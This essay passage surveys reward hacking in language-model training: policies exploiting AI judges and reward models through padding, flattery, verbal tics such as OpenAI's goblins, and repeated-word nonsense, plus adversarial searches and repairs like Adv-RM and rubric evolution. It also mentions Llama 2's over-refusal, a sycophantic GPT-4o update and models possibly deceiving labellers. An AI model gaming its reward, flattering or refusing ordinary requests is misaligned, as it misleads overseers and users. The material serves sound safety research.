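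Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit.

| | Weak judge, medical | Strong judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, science |
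|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% | 76% | 92% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

A stronger judge helped a great deal, which supports Hibbard's expectation that better recognisers would make fewer such mistakes. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did. However, each configuration had only one training run.

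The exploits were mundane. The judge gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. These three faults were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed during training or between the two judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity as the typical exploits. An empty reply meets few criteria, so a rubric probably pushes the policy towards saying too much.

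Checks by people are rare in this work. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) says it has not yet measured its judge's agreement with people or with other judges. Its main check is that rewards also rose on held-out questions, but the same judge scored those, and the policy that wrote "Thought Process:" would have passed such a check with about 90%. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel's decisions on individual criteria with those of medical and scientific graders, and found about as much agreement as human graders have with each other. This makes the panel a reasonable substitute for people on ordinary responses, but the agreement may not hold for responses that training has optimised.

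### Recognising a fault and penalising it

Hibbard thought it contradictory to suppose that a highly intelligent AI would mistake a smiley for a person. Researchers can test this directly with AI judges by asking the same model about the same response in two ways.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

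The models could evidently detect the faults, but still gave the higher reward when they followed the rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for correctness or for leaving things out. During training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

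Zhao and colleagues got a similar result for a simpler fault by removing the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty answers to most GSM8K problems when the prompt included the question and to none when it didn't, with no change to its weights. The comparison covered only wrong responses, so the shorter prompt may also have made the judge reject more correct ones.

These results answer the charge of contradiction even when a single model does all the judging. A model can reward a response despite having the knowledge needed to reject it, because only its answer to the question it was asked becomes the reward. Hibbard still has a reasonable point, since a better question can bring out that knowledge. The invented usage policies are a different kind of failure. Liu and colleagues asked their gold judge to rate overall quality, without a rubric, and warned it about the trick,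 but it still gave high scores. The judge seems not to have detected the fault at all.

A better question for the judge may also stop working once a policy trains against it. Mahmoud and colleagues used the judges without a rubric only to check the finished policy, which had never been trained on those judges' scores.

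## What exploiting outputs look like in training runs and released products

People who train language models have reported many outputs that scored better than they deserved. Most fall into one of three groups, based on how they seem to a reader.

| Group | Typical examples | What a reader makes of a single example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text with too much of a liked feature | Padding, lists and headings everywhere, flattery | Acceptable, but worse than its score suggests |
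| Readable text with an odd habit | Goblins in metaphors, the same opening line in story after story | Fine alone, strange when it keeps coming back |
| Nonsense | One word repeated to the end, bursts of special characters | Plainly broken |

The boundaries between these categories aren't sharp. The over-optimised Reddit summaries and the near-empty answers that fooled AI judges both fall somewhere between an odd habit and nonsense.

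### Length and other excesses

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting writing style, especially length. Policies learn to pad their answers with repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogue replies that a language model wrote when told to be helpful or unhelpful.

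To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. If training had only made responses longer, the average reward within each bin would have stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
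| Rise in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the rise that remains among responses of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Training pairs in which the longer response was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training more than doubled the length of the answers, leaving few length bins with many responses from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which kept the answers near 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

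The last two rows of the table show that the preferred WebGPT answer was the longer one only 55.7% of the time, little more than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models never learned to make confident predictions about most of the training pairs, and that their strong predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response. The reward model had turned a slight tendency towards longer answers in the data into a strong one, and the policy then doubled the length of its answers.

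In a second experiment they threw the reward model away and rewarded length directly:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

If the target is 156 tokens, a response of 156 tokens earns 1, and a response of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's language models then compared the trained policies' answers with those of the untrained policy.

| Win rate against the untrained policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
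|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Trained on length alone, with no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Untrained policy, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On this measure the learned reward models did no better than a reward based only on length. Annotators may themselves favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight samples, even though its answers were shorter on average (118 tokens against 141), so something besides length had improved.

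Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty affects how a policy lengthens its outputs. Repetition is an easy way to add tokens, but repetitive text is unlikely under the reference policy, so the penalty may push the policy towards adding description instead. They did not check the outputs for repetition, so this remains a guess. If they are right, the same reward can produce fuller answers or degenerate ones, depending on how far the penalty lets the policy move from the reference policy.

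Length is not always a fault. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that ordinary users of the site tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough.

Scorers overrate other features too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. When responses differed in vagueness or jargon, their choices disagreed with human preferences more than half the time. The paper traces these biases to the data used to train popular reward models.

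Chatbots of that period had the same features. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", hedging, constant apologies and sycophancy. In 2024, *RLHF roundup*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, described newly trained models that scored highly on a benchmark corrected for length but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

Some excessive behaviour that looks like an exploit may not be one. In 2023, Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, saying it could not help harm "any other living being". Many people blamed too much RLHF. Lambert thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines and choice of data determined the balance between caution and helpfulness. If so, the reward model rewarded roughly what its developers had asked for.

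People can also reward excess directly, without a reward model. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for its Maverick model. The model on the leaderboard was an experimental variant tuned for the site's voters, and Lambert describes its answers as long, full of emoji and relentlessly enthusiastic. The Maverick that Meta released had a reasonable tone and ranked far down the leaderboard. The votes expressed real human preferences, so the case belongs with Yudkowsky's second objection rather than his first.

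### Odd habits

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that is only weakly connected to what the text needs at that point. To find tics, the review recommends comparing a model's text with text written for similar purposes and readers. Counting words isn't enough, since a word may be common because the subject calls for it.

The best-known tics are words such as "delve" and "intricate". Tom Juzek and Zina Ward looked for the cause and found no evidence that it was the models' architecture, the sampling method or the raw training data. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), their comparisons were consistent with a role for RLHF but inconclusive. That paper studies a construction, the emphatic self-correction in which a writer introduces one phrase in order to replace it with a stronger one. It suggests that if preference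 training can make a word more common, it can do the same for a construction, but notes that it did not compare models from before and after such training.

Other habits affect the form or subject of a whole piece. The writer Gwern's page on *mode collapse* mentions tuned models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes, or quietly steer unrhymed verse towards rhyme. While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a scorer of positive sentiment. The model's text then ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started a new story about a wedding.

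The wedding parties are probably as close as fluent prose can come to a galaxy of smiley faces. But the scorer was only a sentiment classifier that took no account of the prompt, so the same happy ending could score well after any prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt is at least somewhat more likely to give an irrelevant wedding a low score.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

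The best-documented verbal habit in a released product began with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

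The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and the staff found that most mentions of goblins came from one of the several personalities ChatGPT offered at the time. The instructions for this personality, "Nerdy", called for enthusiasm about science and a playful use of language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

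The playful instructions explained part of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This is good evidence about the direction of the effect but gives no indication of its size. Outputs that mention goblins may also contain more jokes, which the reward was meant to favour. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the output would have isolated the word's effect.

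The effect need not have been large. Suppose that one reply in a thousand contains a creature word, and that such replies score slightly higher on the Bradley-Terry scale. The formula for the ideal KL-penalised policy then gives these frequencies after training:

| Reward lead of replies with a creature word | Predicted share of labellers who prefer them | Frequency with β = 0.1 | Frequency with β = 0.05 |
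|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.27% | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.73% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% | 96% |

A rise of 175% corresponds to the 0.27% entries. With β at 0.05, a preference that led labellers to pick the goblin just 51 times in 100 would be enough to produce it. OpenAI has not published its settings, so the table shows only how easily training can magnify a bias too small for anyone to notice in the comparisons.

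OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, though from a lower base. OpenAI attributes this to transfer, reinforced by a loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

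OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

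OpenAI has not disclosed whether a trained reward model or a prompted AI judge produced this reward, and the likely cause of the bias depends on which it was. A reward model could have learned the bias from a few labellers who liked mentions of goblins. A judge told to reward playful, nerdy language might have given higher scores to outputs that mentioned creatures because they fitted its instructions.

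In either case, no single goblin was necessarily an error. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. The problem was the repetition, which a scorer that sees one response at a time cannot detect. The goblins resemble the tiled galaxy more than padding does, because the same small thing appeared in so many responses, but those responses still answered the users' questions.

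### Nonsense

Reports of nonsense outputs come mostly from practitioners describing training runs. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a post on X called *RLHF is just barely RL*. He called the reward model a "vibe check" and warned that a policy soon learns to game it. For example, an assistant may start to answer many prompts with "The the the the the the". This looks ridiculous to a person, but the reward model gives it an excellent score because the text is unlike its training data. Developers can add such cases to the training data, he wrote, but the policy will find others. He advised stopping after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

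Karpathy contrasted this with DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could train for as long as its makers liked because nobody can fake a win at Go. He imagined training it instead against a reward model built from 100,000 human opinions about which of two board positions looks better, and expected it to find worthless positions that the reward model scored highly.

Lambert gives a similar example, an answer that just repeats "Javascript". Elsewhere he mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model. He also describes runs that went "off the rails" into repeated text, sudden changes of language or masses of special characters.

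These reports agree with each other and come from people who have trained many models, but they are still anecdotes. Neither Karpathy nor Lambert says which reward model, KL penalty or number of steps led to the repeated words, so we can't tell how much optimisation it took to produce them, or whether the better reward models of 2026 would be as easy to exploit.

The nonsense in these accounts is much simpler than the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 in a direct search. This makes sense if a policy found it. A policy will almost never sample a page of shuffled tokens, but language models sometimes get stuck on a word, and once they have written it several times, they predict it again with growing confidence. Suppose the first 20 repetitions each have a negative log-probability of 5 nats and the next 480 each have 0.05 nats. The whole reply would total 124 nats, compared with about 5,000 for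 500 random tokens at 10 nats each. These figures are invented, but the gap is so wide that their exact values hardly matter.

A model can produce strange text even when no scorer overrates it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model mixed languages in its chains of thought while being trained on mathematics and code with rule-based rewards rather than a learned scorer. The rules did not score the language of the reasoning, so they did not discourage mixing. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable and the model slightly less accurate.

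### What decides the group

What an exploit looks like depends partly on where the search starts. The attackers that found high-scoring gibberish started from gibberish. A policy that starts as a competent chatbot produces responses that differ in length, tone, layout and word choice, so reinforcement learning can amplify those features first.

Starting from a better model may also reduce reward hacking. A 2026 post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of an experiment in which RLHF had seemed to teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. On questions about long passages of text, the reward hacking disappeared when the researchers replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and made the set-up a little more realistic, although the model then learned very little that was useful.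 When they also fixed two bugs, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate. Because they changed the model and the set-up together, the results can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

How far the policy may move from its base model also matters. In the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, one contributor thinks the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, keeping out random gibberish but doing little to constrain the goal a response serves as a whole. A model can therefore still write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to outrageous cheating. This is only an intuition, but it fits how the penalty is calculated, since a dishonest argument can consist entirely of probable tokens.

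How often a feature appears also depends on whether the scorer keeps rewarding more of it. If one goblin raises the score slightly and a second adds nothing, training will put exactly one goblin in every reply. If every additional goblin raises the score, the replies will fill up with goblins until another part of the score or the KL penalty stops the increase. The length reward that Singhal and colleagues designed stops increasing at a target length, which may be one reason its results stayed readable. Kwa and colleagues added a bonus for the word "the" with no such limit, and their model ended up writing little else.

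### Harmless quirks or early symptoms

On one reading, this evidence counts against the smiley-face argument. Most of the exploiting outputs seen in products are padding, flattery, bullet points and occasional mentions of trolls. The scorers behind these faults had evidently learned a good deal about what people like, and the policies produced too much of it. Barnett and colleagues made the same point about misbehaving chatbots. OpenAI also traced its models' mentions of goblins to a particular reward and removed it.

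The opposite reading is that they are the early stage of what the argument predicts. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, takes its title from a story similar to the smiley-face one, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. The essay emphasises that OpenAI applied the reward in one narrow setting, but the behaviour appeared well outside it. The economist Joshua Gans has objected to the paperclip story that a machine would have to improve itself to gain that much power, and would then face a control problem of its own. According to the essay, this objection misses the point. The goblins did spread without any self-improvement.

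But the goblin case is far from a paperclip maximiser. Leakage shows that developers can't confine a reward's effects to the setting they chose, not that those effects grow without limit. In OpenAI's chart, creature mentions fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality and rose again with a model that had learned from contaminated data. One would expect this pattern from a bad habit, whereas a policy that maximised creature mentions would have kept adding more.

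The two readings imply different outcomes if training continues against an unchanged scorer. If the faults only exaggerate human taste, they should level off while the text is still readable. If they are early symptoms, the outputs should go from excess to odd habits to nonsense. The Reddit summaries went through most of that sequence, and Karpathy and Lambert describe the nonsense at its end. This supports the second reading for the reward models of that time. However, the scorer behind the summaries was small, and nobody has published a comparable run against the scorers behind a current product.

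Developers could test for this without a full training run by taking a reply with a known excess, exaggerating it in stages and scoring each version. For the goblins, they could score replies containing one, two, five and fifty of them. If the score peaked at one or two, that would suggest a harmless quirk. It would be much more worrying if the score were still rising at fifty, even if no policy had yet written such a reply. OpenAI has not reported running a test like this.

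### What laboratories stop and filter

Released models are a poor guide to what happens when a reward model is optimised very hard, because developers try to avoid doing this. The clearest case is R1, whose last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, having found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on examples checked by people and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes longer training on such tasks as an open problem.

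The KL penalty can't have provided much of the protection. In the first stage, whose settings DeepSeek mostly kept for the last one, β was 0.001, so a reward lead of 1 could offset a KL divergence of 1,000 nats. The developers also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer counted any divergence from before the replacement. The early stop and some cleaning presumably kept R1 readable. When the developers collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning, they found some outputs "chaotic and difficult to read", and threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

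Even that final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while its results in mathematics and code barely moved. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use AI judges, and a chatbot that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt has scored well on both. R1 also improved from 78.1 to 83.3 on a test where programs check whether it followed instructions, so some of the gain was real. The rest could come from better answers or from answers better suited to the judges.

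Developers also choose which version of a model to release. According to Lambert, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 passed over the checkpoints that AI judges scored highest on chat, so users don't see them, and released one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning.

This filtering catches nonsense more reliably than flattery. A tester can reject "The the the" in about a second, but may enjoy flattery and let it through. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on benchmarks, and users in its trials preferred it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 candidate models have learned to write nonsense and another 100 have learned to flatter. If testing catches 99% of the nonsense models and 30% of the flattering ones, one nonsense model and 70 flattering ones reach the public. Someone who judged by released products would conclude that exploits are nearly always mundane,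 although training had produced both kinds equally often.

Nonsense is easy to catch, which is somewhat reassuring because failures that anyone can spot seldom do much harm. Checks by raters and testers help least with faults that these people cannot see, such as a confident error on a subject none of them knows. Those faults would not appear in lists of odd outputs, and they could be common in models whose outputs read well.

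## Repair: whether more data, ensembles and adversarial training remove the bad optima

The smiley-face argument depends heavily on a feature of Hibbard's 2001 design: engineers freeze the scorer before the stronger machine learns from it. Chatbot developers can retrain a reward model whenever they find a fault. They can also combine several reward models, or search for bad responses that score highly before a policy learns to produce them. In published tests all of these repairs help, but a new, intensive search usually still finds bad responses that score highly.

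### Retraining in rounds

The simplest repair is to pause optimisation partway, collect new comparisons of the responses the policy now writes, train a new reward model on them and continue from the same policy. The new comparisons cover the text that had drifted away from the old training data.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should help if their fitted curve for reinforcement learning holds. In that curve, the gain in gold reward at distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) is d × (α − β × log d). Split the distance into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then contributes

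(d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) equals log d − log k, the k rounds together give

d × (α − β × log d) + β × d × log k.

The first part is the gain from a single long run, so retraining adds βd log k. The next table uses the same invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.4. With these values, the gain from a single run peaks at a distance of 4.5 and falls to zero by 12.2.

| Rounds | Gain at a total distance of 4.5 | Gain at a total distance of 12.2 |
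|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 6.76 |
| 10 | 5.92 | 11.22 |

In effect, each new reward model restarts the curve. With k rounds, the best total distance and the gain at that distance are both k times what they are with one round.

This relies on the distances of successive rounds adding up, which Gao and colleagues assumed based on how the KL divergence grew during their runs, and on α and β staying the same in every round. The second assumption is less plausible, because a policy probably makes the easy improvements first, so α should shrink. The formula must also fail when k is very large, since it predicts unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down below some minimum distance, and they left experiments with several rounds to future work.

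Even if the formula holds, retraining does not help with the losses that α captures, such as those from random noise in the scores. Retraining also needs new labels. If every round used 90,000 comparisons, as the main reward models did, ten rounds would need 900,000.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Developers usually train the models on the same comparisons, varying the random seed or the split of the data, and average their scores. A more conservative version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, so a response loses more reward the more the models' scores differ.

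Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one −1, 1 and 6. Both answers average 2. Subtracting half the standard deviation lowers the ordinary answer's score to 1.96 and the strange one's to 0.53. But if all three models score the strange answer 6, the penalty is zero and it beats the ordinary answer by 6 to 1.96.

Early research found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it, according to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025). The research it summarises includes 2023 papers by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues.

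Shared errors probably limit how much ensembles help. The members often start from the same pretrained language model, and preference training builds on that model's existing representations. If those representations barely distinguish two kinds of text, every reward model built on them will tend to score the two alike. A different seed changes the order of the data but not this starting point. The members also learn from the same labels, so they can all pick up the same slight bias towards long answers. Christian and colleagues found similar token rankings in reward models with the same base, which fits this explanation.

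Ensemble members built on different base models should therefore catch more of each other's mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues found that responses designed to fool one of Nvidia's two Nemotron reward models did not fool the other. This evidence is weakened by the fact that their attack on the larger model searched for responses that the smaller one scored badly.

The same study also tested whether disagreement between two reward models predicts low quality. On ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On responses from an attacker trained to find disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. Small disagreements are mostly noise, so penalising them throughout training may do little good, but a very large one is worth investigating.

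### Using disagreement to find bad responses

Bukharin and colleagues built their own repair, Adv-RM, on this result. They train a language model as an attacker, using two reward models. One is the target, and the other serves as a check on it. When the target scores a response above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

target's score − λ × second model's score.

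Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. The experiments used values of λ between 8 and 12, so the second model's score counts for far more than the target's. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 31, while one that scores 1 on both gets −9. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score well on the target and very badly on the second model.

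Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing the source of the responses. An attack counted as successful if the reward model under attack and the annotators ranked the pair in opposite orders. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

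| Reward model | Weakness the attacker found | Success rate of the attacker | Success rate of the over-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma-based, 27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron, Llama-based, 70B | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The last column is relevant to whether ordinary training reaches the bad optima. In a related experiment with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues noted that over-optimised policies often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Bad responses existed, but finding them mostly required a purpose-built search. However, the over-optimised runs lasted only 240 steps.

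To repair the target, the researchers keep only responses that score above average on it and that produce unusually large disagreement. Each becomes the rejected half of a new training pair, and an ordinary response that the target scores well becomes the preferred half. Nobody has to label these pairs. The researchers add about 1,000 of them to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it too.

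Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. Their best quality rose only slightly in the experiment with a gold reward model, so the repair mainly gave developers more leeway in when to stop training. Two rounds of repair took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 attack responses made the final policy worse, perhaps because the responses were too similar to one another.

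Bukharin and colleagues stopped Adv-RM after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. This is good evidence that the reward model no longer has weaknesses this attacker can find. They acknowledge that the attack would miss any error both reward models share. Zhang and colleagues add that the attacker writes ordinary language, so its search doesn't cover remapped gibberish like the text that outscored GPT-5. A reward model could therefore pass two rounds of Adv-RM and still have alien optima of that kind.

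### Letting the reward model guide the search

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to find its own failures, without a second one for comparison. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a policy on the preference data with every label reversed, so that it tends to write what people rejected. At each step they take this policy's most probable next tokens and choose the one with the best combination of reward and probability. The policy keeps the response bad while the reward model steers it towards a high score. They also steer a well-behaved policy towards good responses that score too low.

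They do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. If an altered response reverses the ranking of its pair, they add it to the training data with the correct label and retrain the model.

REFORM's retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when another language model padded, capitalised, misspelt or added repetition to responses from two safety datasets. Policies trained against the retrained models were about as good as before. But as a search method, REFORM was mainly better at finding good responses that were scored too low. Simpler methods did about as well at finding overrated bad responses, which matter more for the smiley-face argument. The robustness test also used four fixed kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show what a new search would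 find.

*ARES* (2026), which repairs a policy and its reward model together, has a similar limitation because its large gains were measured on a fixed test. The repaired reward model improved from 78.7% to 94.8% on a set of adversarial safety examples and changed little on ordinary chat and reasoning.

### Attacking a repaired scorer again

Tamber and colleagues ran new searches against repaired reward models. During training, they copied each response with a small change, such as a misspelling, a swapped token or an unrelated sentence, and penalised the reward model if the copy scored higher than the original. They also trained it on small shifts in its internal representation of the text, chosen to make its predictions worse. They then used their large search budget to edit rejected responses to 100 prompts until these scored higher than the preferred ones.

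| Type of edit | Success rate, ordinary reward model | Success rate, repaired reward model | Average rounds of search, ordinary | Average rounds of search, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The averages count a failed search as 512 rounds. The repair worked much better against the first two types of edit, which the training had included, than against the third, which it had not. The repaired model was still far from robust, although some of the word swaps may have turned a bad answer into a better one, since the experiment counts every edited response that scores above the preferred one.

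The repair still improved training. An AI judge preferred the policy trained against the repaired reward model to one trained against the ordinary model by 46% to 43% under a weak KL penalty, and by 46% to 40% when the penalty was doubled, with the rest ties. The policy trained against the repaired model also drifted less from its starting point. Making a reward model somewhat harder to fool can therefore help even if an attacker with a large budget still succeeds.

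The clearest example of repeated repair comes from rubrics. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write professional tasks, mostly medical, with a rubric for each. An adversary then read the rubric and wrote an answer that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. The researchers treated a rubric as exploitable unless the honest answer outscored the adversary's by at least 0.20, and nearly 99% of the original rubrics failed this test.

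Dai and colleagues repair a rubric by having the model propose new criteria and keeping only those that favour the honest answer over the exploit. Each criterion must either reward content that only the honest answer has or penalise an error that only the exploit makes. The adversary then attacks again, and the researchers adopt the new rubric if the exploit's lead over the honest answer has shrunk. They make at most two repairs per task.

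The exploits' average lead over the honest answers fell from 0.43 to 0.01. This drop somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers kept only the repairs that had reduced the lead in the latest attack, and some of those attacks may just have been weak. During training, the adversary found a new exploit after the first repair in 247 of 293 cases.

Both sides of the squiggle dispute can find support in these numbers. Yudkowsky expected each repair to leave other faults for the next search, and about 84% of the time it did. But the new exploits gained much less than the old ones, and training puts little pressure on a policy to learn a trick that scores about the same as an honest answer, unless the trick is much easier to produce. A policy trained on the repaired rubrics also scored 0.533 on a medical test with criteria written by physicians, compared with 0.506 for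 one trained using a version of the method without an adversary.

### Whether size is enough

Christiano thought that larger reward models would help, but he expected to combine them with adversarial training rather than rely on size alone. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supports that combination. It attacked text classifiers, such as email spam filters, by adding ten tokens to the end of the text.

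Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were only slightly harder to fool, and the trend was noisy. Changing the random seed or the pretraining checkpoint could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

With adversarial training, size mattered much more. Larger models learned from fewer attacked examples and ended up more robust. After ten rounds of training against a gradient search on film reviews, a search three times as long succeeded against the larger models less than 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smaller ones. Larger models also gained some protection from a different attack not used in training. However, the adversarially trained models had at most about a billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't hold compute equal, because each round of training takes more compute for a larger model.

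The evidence from reward models is consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that larger models allowed more optimisation before the gold reward fell, but the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model still gave high scores to text without punctuation. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges and found that the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested was easier to fool than one a tenth of its size.

### Gleave and Greenblatt on whether vulnerability matters

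If every repair leaves some exploits behind, does it matter? Adam Gleave and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, argued about this in 2023.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, Gleave argues that most plans for making AI safe use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. The main system is trained to raise the helper's score, so training rewards it for exploiting the helper's mistakes. Human feedback can correct this, but the main system may find exploits faster than people can label them, or learn to deceive the people. The essay put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%. Both estimates used a fairly low standard, which required only that a system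 be safe from practical attacks with catastrophic results.

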